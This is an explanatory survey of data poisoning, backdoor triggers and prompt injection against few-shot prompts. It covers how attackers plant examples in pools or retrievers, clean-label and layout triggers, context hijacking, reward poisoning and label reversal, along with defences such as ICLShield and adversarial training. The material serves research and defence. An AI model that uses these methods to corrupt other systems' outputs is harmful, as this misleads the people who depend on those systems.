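# Prompt injection and data poisoning in few-shot prompting

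## How few-shot prompts are built and who can tamper with them

Few-shot prompting sets a task for a large language model, a program that continues text, by placing a few worked examples before the question. The examples show the model what kind of continuation to produce. For instance, a developer who wants to sort customer reviews can give the model three reviews, each with the correct verdict, and then a fourth without one.

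Anyone who can write or change the examples in a few-shot prompt can influence the model's output. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters stored examples to make the model err later. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text as ordinary data, and the model treats it as part of its instructions or examples. Neither attack requires access to the model itself.

Few-shot prompting became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The researchers compared prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Using examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, is called in-context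 learning. Because the weights don't change, a false example affects the model only while it is in the prompt. However, if the false example is saved in a store of examples, it can return every time a program draws on that store.

### A prompt written out

Suppose a shop wants to sort reviews of a coffee machine. The reviews below are invented, but the layout comes from *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024), which used it for film reviews.

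```
Classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative.

Review: The water tank cracked within a week.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Quiet, quick and simple to clean.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The lid never closed properly.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I have used it every morning since March.
Sentiment:
```

The model should continue with "positive". The last review contains no word of praise, so the model has to rely on its own knowledge of language to classify it. The examples supply the task and the form of the answer. Each of the three completed pairs is a demonstration, and the unfinished review at the end is the query.

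Yu and colleagues write the general form as follows:

```
P = I ⊕ π(x1, y1) ⊕ π(x2, y2) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xk, yk) ⊕ π(x_query, ∗)
```

Here P is the whole prompt, I is the instruction, and each (x, y) is an input with its output. The sign ⊕ means that one piece of text follows another, and ∗ marks the missing answer. The function π puts each pair into the chosen layout and turns a stored label such as 0 or 1 into a word such as "negative" or "positive". In the coffee machine prompt, k is 3. The prediction is the permitted label that the model gives the highest probability after processing P. For longer answers, Liu, Shen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021). Each token's probability depends on the examples, the query and the answer so far, so a single demonstration can affect every word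 of the output.

The model receives all this as one string. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, only a line break separates one example from the next. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends wrapping examples in tags so that the model can tell them from instructions. Tags make the boundaries clearer, but they are also text in the same string.

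### How a program chooses the examples

A developer often has far more examples than a prompt needs. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023) treats selection as picking k demonstrations from a much larger pool of N to make the right output the most likely one.

The simplest rule is to use a fixed list of examples, which the developer writes into the prompt once and every query shares. *Example selectors*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library LangChain, calls such examples "hardcoded" and contrasts them with examples that a program selects for each query. A fixed list can be very short. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* advises starting with one example and adding more only if the output is still unsatisfactory.

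A program can also draw the k examples at random. According to *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2024), early research relied on random draws or hand-written examples. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that random selection remains common for prompts with very many examples.

Other rules choose examples based on the query. A program called a retriever ranks the stored items by their similarity to the query, and the top k go into the prompt. Some retrievers count shared words, usually with the BM25 formula, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the pool. Others use an encoder, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. KATE, the method of Liu and colleagues, encodes the query and every example in the pool, then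 takes the k examples whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

The two kinds of retriever can rank the same examples differently. For example, the shop's pool might also hold the reviews "It leaked every morning in March" and "Part of our breakfast routine for half a year". A word-overlap retriever would rank the leak complaint high because it shares four words with the query. An embedding retriever might well rank the breakfast review higher, even though it shares no words with the query, because both describe long, regular use.

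In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe a family of methods that select the examples that most reduce the model's uncertainty. These methods require more computation because they run the model separately for every pairing of query and candidate.

In kNN-ICL, as Yu and colleagues implement it, stored examples also influence the answer through a vote. Before any query arrives, the program places each stored example in the query position of a short prompt and runs the model. It saves the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, together with the example's label. For a real query the program computes the same probabilities and looks for the stored sets that differ least from them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The labels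 of those neighbours then vote. The vote has a weight of 0.2 in the final score and the model's own prediction a weight of 0.8, so a false label in the pool can count even if the example never appears in the prompt. (The literature also uses the name kNN-ICL for a different method, which helps a model turn a user's request into a structured command.)

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, can take its examples from its own history. It stores past tasks with the actions it took and retrieves the records most similar to the current task. In each demonstration, the old task is the input and the old actions are the output. Somebody presumably checked the labels in the coffee machine prompt, but an agent's records may enter memory unchecked. NIST describes a related loop in which an agent acts on the model's output and feeds the results back to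 the model as new context.

### Why developers prefer similar examples

Accuracy depends on which examples the prompt contains. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 five random sets of examples for the same sentiment task, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They also tested it on 100 factual questions, where it gave exactly correct answers to 46.0% when prompted with the ten examples in the pool nearest to each question, but only 31.0% with the ten farthest.

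In a larger test, the examples came from one collection of film reviews and the reviews to be classified came from another. Accuracy averaged 87.95% with random examples. It reached 91.99% with nearest neighbours, and 93.43% when the encoder had been further trained on sentiment data. With the ordinary encoder, a simple vote over the labels of the nearest examples, without GPT-3, scored 50.20%, about the same as guessing, so the retriever was not doing the classification by itself.

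Newer models also gain from examples similar to the input, but the gain varies by task. Kweon and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 44.11% without examples, 46.42% with random ones, 50.79% with word-overlap retrieval and 66.25% with nearest neighbours. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the same model scored 64.70% without examples, 63.47% with random ones and 65.59% with nearest neighbours. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting advertisements for illicit goods, found that word-overlap and embedding retrieval both beat random choice at almost every number of examples. Anthropic's guide also recommends examples that closely mirror the real use, with enough variety that the model does not pick up unintended patterns.

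Selecting examples by similarity can also improve an attacker's odds. SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, has 67,348 training examples. If a program draws eight of them at random for each prompt, one planted example reaches about one prompt in 8,400. If an attacker controls 1% of the pool, roughly 8% of prompts contain at least one planted example. Nearest-neighbour selection removes much of this dilution, because the attacker can write an example that closely resembles the queries of interest, and the retriever may then include it in the prompts for those queries.

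### Where an attacker can reach the prompt

The coffee machine prompt again, with the point of access beside each part:

```
ASSEMBLY   Classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative.

POOL       Review: The water tank cracked within a week.
POOL       Sentiment: negative

POOL       Review: Quiet, quick and simple to clean.
POOL       Sentiment: positive

POOL       Review: The lid never closed properly.
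POOL       Sentiment: negative

RANKING    (which three examples appear above, and in what order)

QUERY      Review: I have used it every morning since March.
ASSEMBLY   Sentiment:
```

Anyone whose writing may become an example can influence the pool. In the shop's case, customers write the reviews and employees or contractors label them, so a hostile customer controls an example's wording but usually not its label, while a hostile contractor controls the label. Software can give more people this access. LangChain's similarity selector has a function that adds new examples to the store, so an application that saves approved answers could let its users add text to the pool, depending on how the developer connects the function.

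*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls the part of the dataset that concerns one task, such as the reviews of a single brand. The attacker does not know which model the victim uses, how many examples the prompt contains, how it is laid out or which queries will arrive, but can prepare the altered examples using a freely available model. This is one of the more realistic access assumptions in these studies, at least where the pool of examples comes from public text.

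An attacker who can add text to the pool can influence the ranking by making that text resemble the expected queries. Interfering with the retriever itself takes more than adding text. The encoder often comes from a third party, and Yu and colleagues, like many developers, used encoders that anyone can download. NIST warns that attackers can offer maliciously designed models for others to build on, and an attacker could distribute an encoder the same way. The operator of the database that holds the embeddings could also change the order of results. LangChain's *How to select examples by similarity* shows developers how to connect an existing database, which may already contain entries they did not write.

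Anyone with access to the assembled prompt can change the instruction, the layout and the final set of examples. This includes the developer's staff and any intruder on the server that assembles it. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, assume that the attacker can manipulate the whole deployment while users only send queries. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker with that much control could simply change the model's answer after it is produced. The assumption is easier to accept when the attacker is an outsider who supplies one component, such as a ready-made prompt that developers copy from a public collection.

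The query is the most exposed part of the prompt. When a few-shot prompt is used to classify reviews or filter emails and comments, anyone who submits one writes a query. *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only the query. This attacker cannot inspect the model or send it trial messages while preparing the text, which is a realistic limit where repeated attempts would raise an alarm.

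### Poisoning, backdoors, injection and jailbreaks

The common names for these attacks overlap because they refer to different features. "Data poisoning" refers to what the attacker controls, which is the stored examples, and the attacker's aim can vary. In the attack that He, Xu and colleagues describe, the attacker wants to make the model less accurate across a whole task, so any wrong answer helps.

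A backdoor makes a model give the answer an attacker wants when a chosen word, phrase or format appears, and lets it work normally otherwise. The normal behaviour helps the attack go unnoticed. Earlier backdoors of this kind relied on further training of the model, but Zhao and colleagues plant theirs through the demonstrations alone. In one version, they insert a harmless-looking sentence, the trigger, into some of the negative examples and leave every label correct, which makes it a clean-label attack. The model then tends to classify queries containing that sentence as negative. In the other version, the layout of the examples is the trigger, so the user's query doesn't need to be altered. Planting such examples in a pool is both data poisoning and a backdoor attack.

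Prompt injection depends on the model giving supplied text a role the developer did not intend. In the shop's prompt, a customer could lay out part of a review like another demonstration, so that the model treats that part as an example. NIST calls injection direct when the attacker is the main user of the system, and indirect when the attacker alters a document, web page or other resource that the system later reads.

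A jailbreak is an attempt to obtain output that the developer has tried to block, such as instructions for causing harm. The attacker is normally the user, and NIST classifies this purpose under "misuse enablement". An attacker has little to gain from jailbreaking a program that only labels reviews, but more to gain from jailbreaking a general assistant. One possible method is to put false examples in the prompt.

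Researchers on in-context learning mostly call tampering with an example pool "data poisoning". Under NIST's definition, however, data poisoning requires control over training data. An example pool supplies text when the model is used, so tampering with it fits better under what NIST calls resource control, the capability behind indirect prompt injection.

### Three meanings of "attack success rate"

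Most of these studies sum up an attack in one percentage, the attack success rate, but they do not all compute it the same way.

Yu and colleagues measure the relative loss of accuracy, which is the drop in accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy without the attack. Every error counts, whichever wrong label the model gives.

Zhao and colleagues take the test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label, insert the trigger, and measure the share that the model assigns to the target.

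*ICL-Evader* measures the absolute fall in recall, which is recall without the attack minus recall under attack, for the class that the attacker wants to hide. Recall is the share of a class that a classifier recognises, such as the share of toxic comments that a filter catches.

The invented results below show how much the three can differ. An attacker wants negative reviews to pass as positive and tries two attacks on the same 200 reviews.

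| True label | Correct without attack | Correct under attack A | Correct under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (100 reviews) | 80 | 24 | 40 |
| Positive (100 reviews) | 90 | 96 | 45 |
| All (200 reviews) | 170 | 120 | 85 |

Attack A has three different success rates for the same set of answers, depending on the measure used. Accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, a relative loss of 29% (25 divided by 85). The model now labels 76 of the 100 negative reviews positive, so the target-label share is 76%. Recall for negative reviews drops from 80% to 24%, a fall of 56 percentage points.

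The measures also rank the two attacks differently. Attack B cuts accuracy from 85% to 42.5%, a relative loss of 50%, which is well above attack A's. But its target-label share is 60% and it lowers recall by 40 points, both less than attack A. The rankings differ because attack B also causes many positive reviews to be misclassified. Only the accuracy measure counts those errors, and they don't help this attacker.

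The measures also differ because the model makes mistakes even without an attack. It already labels 20 negative reviews positive, so an attack that changed no answers would score 20% on the target-label share and zero on the other two measures. An attack that made the model answer "positive" to everything would score 100% on that share, although it had only broken the classifier. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by also reporting clean accuracy, the accuracy on queries without a trigger.

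He, Huang and colleagues criticize another common practice, testing only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, because it discards much of the test set if the classifier is weak. Their own measure, the fall in recall, cannot exceed the original recall, which is 80 points in the invented case. It can also be negative if the altered text helps the classifier. They therefore add a relative version, the fall in recall divided by the original recall, which is 70% for attack A.

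## What mathematical models predict about one bad example

Some researchers study tampered examples in models small enough to analyse exactly. They replace the reviews and labels of a real prompt with numbers, and the task is a hidden rule connecting each input x with its output y. They can then calculate how far one altered example moves the model's answer. Large language models are far more complicated, so these predictions still need testing on them.

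### How one example can set the answer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central step, attention, combines information from different parts of the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) analyses a transformer with a single layer and linear attention. Linear attention omits the softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. The model is trained on prompts whose examples follow a rule of the form y = w · x, where w and x are lists of numbers and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Every prompt has a different w, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

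They proved that an attacker who replaces one example can make this model give any chosen output. The proof uses a formula for the trained model's prediction from M examples:

```
prediction = (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · W x_query)
```

W is a matrix that the model acquires in training. The full expression for the layer's output has other terms, including one with the squares of the labels. With the starting weights that the proof assumes, however, training keeps the weights on those terms at zero. If W also leaves the query unchanged, the formula becomes:

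```
prediction = (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)
```

The model multiplies each example's label by the example's similarity to the query, then averages the results. One step of gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a rule by adjusting it to reduce the error, gives the same prediction. Starting from w = 0, a step of size 1 gives w = (1/M) Σ y_i x_i, which is then applied to the query.

Suppose a prompt has four examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2. For a query of x = 1, the model predicts (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. An attacker wants it to predict −5 and can change one label. The four contributions must add up to −20. The three unchanged examples contribute 6, so the altered label must be −26. The attacker could instead leave the label at 2 and change the input to −13, because 2 × (−13) is also −26.

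The theorem covers any number of examples and any target output, at every stage of training. The attacker can replace any one of the examples, because the formula doesn't depend on their order. Changing a label fails only if that example's similarity to the query is exactly zero, which has probability zero when the inputs are random. The weakness comes from averaging without checking for outliers. A method that took the median of the four labels would still give 2. Anwar and colleagues note that ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, has the same weakness.

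The false label has to become more extreme as the number of examples grows. With M examples instead of four, the attacker needs a label of 2 − 7M, which is −68 for ten examples, −278 for forty and −698 for a hundred. All the other labels are 2, so a simple range check would find the false one.

Changing the input can be less conspicuous when it consists of many numbers. In the researchers' experiments, each input has 20 random numbers and each prompt has 40 examples. By a rough calculation with the simplified formula, an attacker who wants to move the prediction by the size of a typical label needs either a label about nine times the typical size or an input that points in the direction of the query and is about twice the typical length.

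The attacker also has to know the query, the other examples and the model's weights. Someone who plants a review in a shop's example pool normally knows none of these exactly.

Most few-shot classifiers also limit what a label can be. If the labels in the four-example prompt were +1 and −1, changing one of four positive labels would lower the prediction only from 1 to 0.5, which is still positive. If the inputs stay in their normal range, the attacker needs to control about half the examples to change the predicted label.

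Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, found the same threshold in a more realistic setting. They trained one-layer linear transformers on classification prompts in which some examples contained an outlier, an added pattern that made the label random. These models handled new tasks reliably only if fewer than half of the examples contained outliers. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has a gate that can reduce the weight of suspicious examples, and it stayed accurate when a larger share of the examples contained outliers. However, the guarantee for Mamba covers only outliers that combine patterns from its training, not new kinds that an attacker might use.

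### Experiments with small transformers

Anwar and colleagues also tested transformers with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They trained them from scratch on the same regression tasks, not on text. The main tests used eight-layer models and averaged results over 1,000 prompts and three training runs with different random starting weights.

Each attack started with a few randomly chosen examples, set the parts under attack to zero, and adjusted them step by step to bring the model's answer closer to a target, which usually came from an unrelated rule. Two errors measured the effect. The ground-truth error is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one, and the targeted attack error is the squared distance between the model's answer and the attacker's target. An attack that raises the ground-truth error without reducing the targeted attack error has made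 the answer worse without controlling it.

Changing the input of a single example brought the answer very close to the target. Attacks on labels generally needed several examples, although one is enough in a linear transformer, according to the theorem. The size of the required label may be part of the reason, since ordinary least squares showed the same pattern when the attack ran for a fixed number of steps.

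They then tried adversarial training, in which the model learns to answer attacked prompts correctly. Some models had this training from the start, for 500,000 steps. Others had 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 adversarial steps. The two methods worked about equally well, so adding 100,000 adversarial steps after ordinary training was enough. Models trained against attacks on three examples also became much more resistant to attacks on seven, especially when the attacks changed inputs.

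Training against altered labels gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Training against altered labels also reduced accuracy on clean prompts to some extent, while training against altered inputs reduced it very little. The researchers advise caution because linear regression is such a simple task.

Related theory supports the finding that training against a small attack can help against a larger one. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) analyses a linear-attention model where the attacker adds false examples after the genuine ones. Training against short additions improved resistance to longer ones, according to the summary in Kumano (2026), *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*.

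Kumano's own theorem covers a different attack, in which the attacker alters the query and leaves the examples clean. For one family of classification tasks, a deep enough, adversarially trained linear transformer approaches the lowest possible error as the number of clean examples grows, even on new tasks. This robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered queries and requires more examples than ordinary prediction.

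Anwar and colleagues also tested whether an attack prepared on one model would work on another. Among models with three or six layers, attacks transferred well between copies that differed only in their random starting weights. Transfer became steadily worse in larger models. The attack calculated from the theorem caused large errors in the GPT-2-style models but did not bring their answers close to the target.

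Controlling the exact answer therefore looks much harder than causing errors for an attacker who has to prepare examples on a substitute model. The poisoning attack of He, Xu and colleagues only needs to cause errors, so their assumption that a substitute is freely available is more plausible.

### Misleading a model with true statements

An attacker may not need false labels. In context hijacking, true but misleading statements before a question lead the model to a wrong answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, give an example with the tennis player Rafael Nadal. GPT-2 correctly completed a sentence about his best sport with "tennis". The researchers then put repeated copies of a statement that he is not good at basketball before the sentence. The small version, with 12 layers, switched to "basketball"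 after two copies, the medium version, with 24 layers, after eight, and the large version, with 36 layers, after eleven.

One analysis uses a linear transformer that sorts inputs into two classes. Training gives the model a general idea of the rule before it receives any examples in the prompt, much as a language model's training already links Nadal with tennis. The attacker creates an example by moving a copy of the query to the boundary between the two classes and giving it the label of the opposite class. The example is almost identical to the query, and its label is technically correct because the example lies on the boundary. The attacker repeats this example N times.

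In their analysis, each of the model's L layers performs one step of gradient descent, starting from the rule learned in training. The best step size shrinks as the number of layers or the number n of examples in each training prompt increases. If N is small compared with n, the hijacking examples barely move the model away from its original rule. For larger N, the researchers proved an upper limit on the error:

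```
error ≤ c1 − c2 (1 − a/L)^L
```

Here c1 and c2 are positive constants, d is how many numbers each input contains, and a is proportional to Nd/n, apart from logarithmic factors. More hijacking examples raise the limit, while longer training prompts and more layers lower it.

The formula also implies that adding layers soon stops helping much. With a = 0.5, the term (1 − a/L)^L is 0.50 for one layer and 0.59 for four, and it can never exceed 0.61. In tests with trained linear transformers, deeper models were more accurate under attack, but accuracy fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, as the number of hijacking examples grew. The GPT-2 results fit the prediction about depth, but the three versions also differ in width and total size, so the results do not isolate the effect of depth.

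Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from additional layers. Their result probably differs from that of Li, Zhang and colleagues because the two studies give the attacker different abilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues allow only repeated examples of one fixed type, whereas Anwar and colleagues let the attacker optimise the altered example against the model itself. A deeper model may resist fixed examples better and still be vulnerable to an optimised attack.

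*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies an attacker who shifts the whole distribution of tasks given to a linear transformer, instead of planting one example. The largest shift the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its attention head dimension, a measure of the layer's capacity. Tests on 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters qualitatively supported this, but only for models that could already learn from examples. The result does not show that a larger model would resist a single optimised example.

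### Poisoned rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A transformer can do this in context, using a record of earlier actions and rewards in its prompt to choose each action. An attacker can therefore mislead it by falsifying the recorded rewards, much as they could by supplying a false label. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) tested this in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* with a small four-layer transformer called DPT.

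In the main experiment, the agent chose among five options 500 times. Each option had an average payoff between 0 and 1, with random variation around it. The attacker could alter the reward the agent saw for about 40% of the choices, within a limited budget. The researchers measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would produce a regret of about 167.

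They compared the ordinary model with an adversarially trained one and with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for such choices. One attacker added random shifts to the rewards. For each method, they also trained a stronger attacker to do as much damage as possible.

| Method | No attack | Random shifts | Attacker trained against the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
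| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |

Adversarial training more than halved the regret under the strongest attack but made performance slightly worse when there was no attack. It did not help against random shifts, which suggests that the model learned to correct the particular distortions used in training.

A similar limit appeared when an adaptive attacker chose each false reward after looking at the agent's earlier actions. A model trained only against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 22.8 against that kind of attacker and 88.1 against an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret against them to 37.1, but regret without any attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3.

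Sasnauskas and colleagues give the attacker far more than one example, so their figures do not measure the effect of a single false record. Their results show that a model can learn from a partly false history if it was trained to handle that kind of falsehood. Language model agents that reuse past records usually do not get this training.

### Examples as evidence for one task or another

The regression models fit a rule to the examples, while the Bayesian account treats the examples as evidence about which task the prompt contains, out of the many covered in the language model's training. Each example makes some of these tasks more probable and others less so. In this account, a poisoned example succeeds by raising the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's task.

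Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, apply the idea to backdoors. Their dual-learning hypothesis is that a model with poisoned examples in its prompt learns two tasks at once. In the shop's case, one task would be to classify reviews by sentiment, and the other would be to answer "negative" whenever the trigger appears. Let b1 be the model's belief in the true task, meaning the probability it assigns to that task, and b2 its belief in the attacker's task. For a query with the trigger whose correct answer is "positive", the chance of the attacker's answer is:

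```
P(negative) = P(negative | true task) × b1 + P(negative | attacker's task) × b2
```

Ren and colleagues assume perfect behaviour under each task. The true task then never leads to "negative" for this query, and the attacker's task always does. The two probabilities on the right become 0 and 1, which leaves b2. Since the two beliefs add up to 1, this can be rewritten with R, the ratio of b1 to b2:

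```
P(negative) = b2 / (b1 + b2) = 1 / (1 + R)
```

If the model assigns both tasks equal probability, R is 1 and the attack succeeds half the time. The task probabilities in this equation depend on both the query and the examples. Ren and colleagues replace them with probabilities based on the examples alone and present 1/(1 + R) as an upper bound on the attack's success rate.

Bayes' rule shows how the examples change R. It starts at a prior ratio, which reflects how much more probable the true task seemed before any examples. Each example then multiplies R by the probability of its label under the true task divided by the probability of that label under the attacker's task:

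```
R = prior ratio × (poisoned factor)^m × (clean factor)^n
```

Here m is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. Suppose the prior ratio is 4, each poisoned example multiplies R by 0.25, and each clean example multiplies it by 1.5. With three poisoned and four clean examples, R is 4 × 0.25³ × 1.5⁴, or about 0.32, and the bound is about 0.76. With eight clean examples, R rises to about 1.6 and the bound falls to about 0.38. The same invented factors give these bounds for other prompts:

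| Clean examples | No poisoned examples | One poisoned example | Three poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

With these factors, cancelling one poisoned example takes between three and four clean ones. One poisoned example among four clean ones roughly triples the bound but does not give the attacker control. Ren and colleagues used this reasoning to build ICLShield, a defence that adds clean examples to the prompt.

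### How well the assumptions hold

The claim of an upper bound depends on assuming that the two beliefs vary independently from query to query, which conflicts with the rest of the model. If there are only two tasks, the two beliefs add up to 1, so one must fall whenever the other rises, and they can be independent only if neither changes.

Without that assumption, 1/(1 + R) is the attack's average success rate over queries, and the rate on an individual query can exceed this supposed limit. Suppose R is 1 and there are two equally common queries. The attack could succeed 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other, which averages to the 50% given by the formula. Even the average is correct only if the queries come from the distribution assumed in the model, and queries containing a planted trigger probably do not.

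If the model behaved perfectly, a wrongly labelled example would have a probability of zero under the true task, so a single one would reduce R to zero and guarantee the attacker's success. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so the poisoned factor would be 1 and the examples would have no effect. The factor of 0.25 in the illustration makes sense only if the model sometimes makes mistakes under the true task.

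Such mistakes also weaken the bound. If the true task leads to the attacker's answer 10% of the time, the bound for three poisoned and eight clean examples rises from 0.38 to about 0.45.

The evidence for exactly two tasks is limited. Ren and colleagues compared poisoned examples with written instructions on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. One instruction described the sentiment task, and the other told the model to answer "negative" when the trigger appeared. The examples and the instructions produced similar distributions of answers. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not rule out other tasks, such as always answering "negative" or copying the label of the most similar example.

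Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the Bayesian account more thoroughly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that matched a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one, and measured how often the model then gave matching answers. The probability stayed low at first, then rose sharply and levelled off. A Bayesian formula with two tasks fitted this curve well. Across five sets of questions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with results held out of the fitting, including results from tests in which the researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity.

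In their results, however, each additional example counted for less instead of contributing a constant factor. The evidence from N examples grew in proportion to N^(1−α), with α above zero. If α were 0.5, for instance, eight clean examples would provide about 1.4 times as much evidence as four on a logarithmic scale, instead of twice as much. Applying this to the clean examples in the illustration would raise the bound for three poisoned and eight clean examples from 0.38 to about 0.62. Adding clean examples would still help, but less than the simple formula suggests. Bigelow and colleagues used examples that all supported the same personality, so they did not test how a model weighs clean examples against poisoned ones.

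### Which predictions could hold for large language models

Dilution is the most likely of these effects to carry over. In both kinds of model, one bad example has less influence as the number of clean examples grows. Anwar and colleagues confirmed this in their GPT-2-style transformers, where longer prompts reduced the effect of a fixed number of altered examples.

The two formulas give different predictions for a prompt that gets longer while its share of bad examples stays the same. In the regression formula, only the share matters, and the GPT-2-style transformers behaved roughly this way. In the Bayesian formula, a longer prompt strengthens whichever side already has more evidence. Doubling three poisoned and eight clean examples to six and sixteen raises the bound from 0.38 to 0.61. Running the same comparison on a large language model could distinguish between the two. The result matters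 for applications that draw their examples from a pool where an attacker controls a certain percentage.

Exact control through one extreme example is much less likely to carry over to few-shot classifiers. It requires a label of unlimited size, a model that averages its examples without checking for outliers, and detailed knowledge of the prompt and the weights. A few-shot classifier permits only a short list of labels, and the theorem's attack did not control the answer even in small transformers with ordinary attention. An attacker may still be able to change a classifier's label with a single example when the model is close to undecided, because a small change is then enough.

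The theory does not firmly predict whether larger models are more vulnerable to a bad example. They may resist irrelevant or misleading examples better, but they may also learn faster from the examples in a prompt, including the false ones. Adversarial training looks promising in small models, although its benefits shrank when the attack differed from the one used in training. For a language model, the training would also have to cover changes in wording, which are much more varied than changes to a list of 20 numbers.

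## Experiments that alter the wording or labels of the examples

An attacker with access to the example pool can change an example's label, its wording or both. Relabelling is easier because it needs no model or search. At the coffee machine shop, a hostile contractor only has to mark some good reviews "negative". The damage depends on how closely language models follow the labels in a prompt, and researchers have disagreed about this since 2022.

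### Do the labels matter?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Scores fell by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores more, usually by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the prompt is laid out.

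Some of these models had little accuracy to lose, because they barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels. Random labels also don't teach the model a different rule, since in a two-class task about half of them are right by chance and the wrong ones contradict the right ones. In the Bayesian account, they weaken the evidence for the true task without adding evidence for any other. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification, although it still did better than with no examples. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to their work, reanalysed the experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels was not consistent across settings.

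The number of classes also makes a difference. He, Xu and colleagues included random labels as a comparison in their study of data poisoning. With random labels, Llama2-7B lost 6.5 points on SST-2, which has two classes, but 29.5 points on a set of Twitter messages sorted into four emotions, where a random label is right only a quarter of the time. GPT-4 lost about 3 points on each dataset. (The paper describes the losses from random labels as below 7%, which does not match its table of results.)

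An attacker could go further and reverse the labels consistently. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed an increasing share of the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 examples of each class in every prompt. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples' labels would keep its accuracy, while one that followed them perfectly would drop from, say, 90% to 10% when all the labels were reversed.

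The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was reversed, so it gave the reversed answer to 77.5% of the queries. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, and many small models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label. They also found that the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on written instructions, never fell clearly below guessing. But this training does not guarantee resistance, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions.

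Later results make the role of model size less clear. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reported that even models with just over a billion parameters, including some Mamba models, learned reversed labels on some tasks.

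In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reversed all the labels in prompts with up to eight examples. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on SST-2, compared with 92.5% when the labels were correct. Its average across eight datasets fell from 79.3% to 52.8%, below the 69.5% it reached with no examples. The loss varied by task, and accuracy at judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell only from 78.4% to 71.6%.

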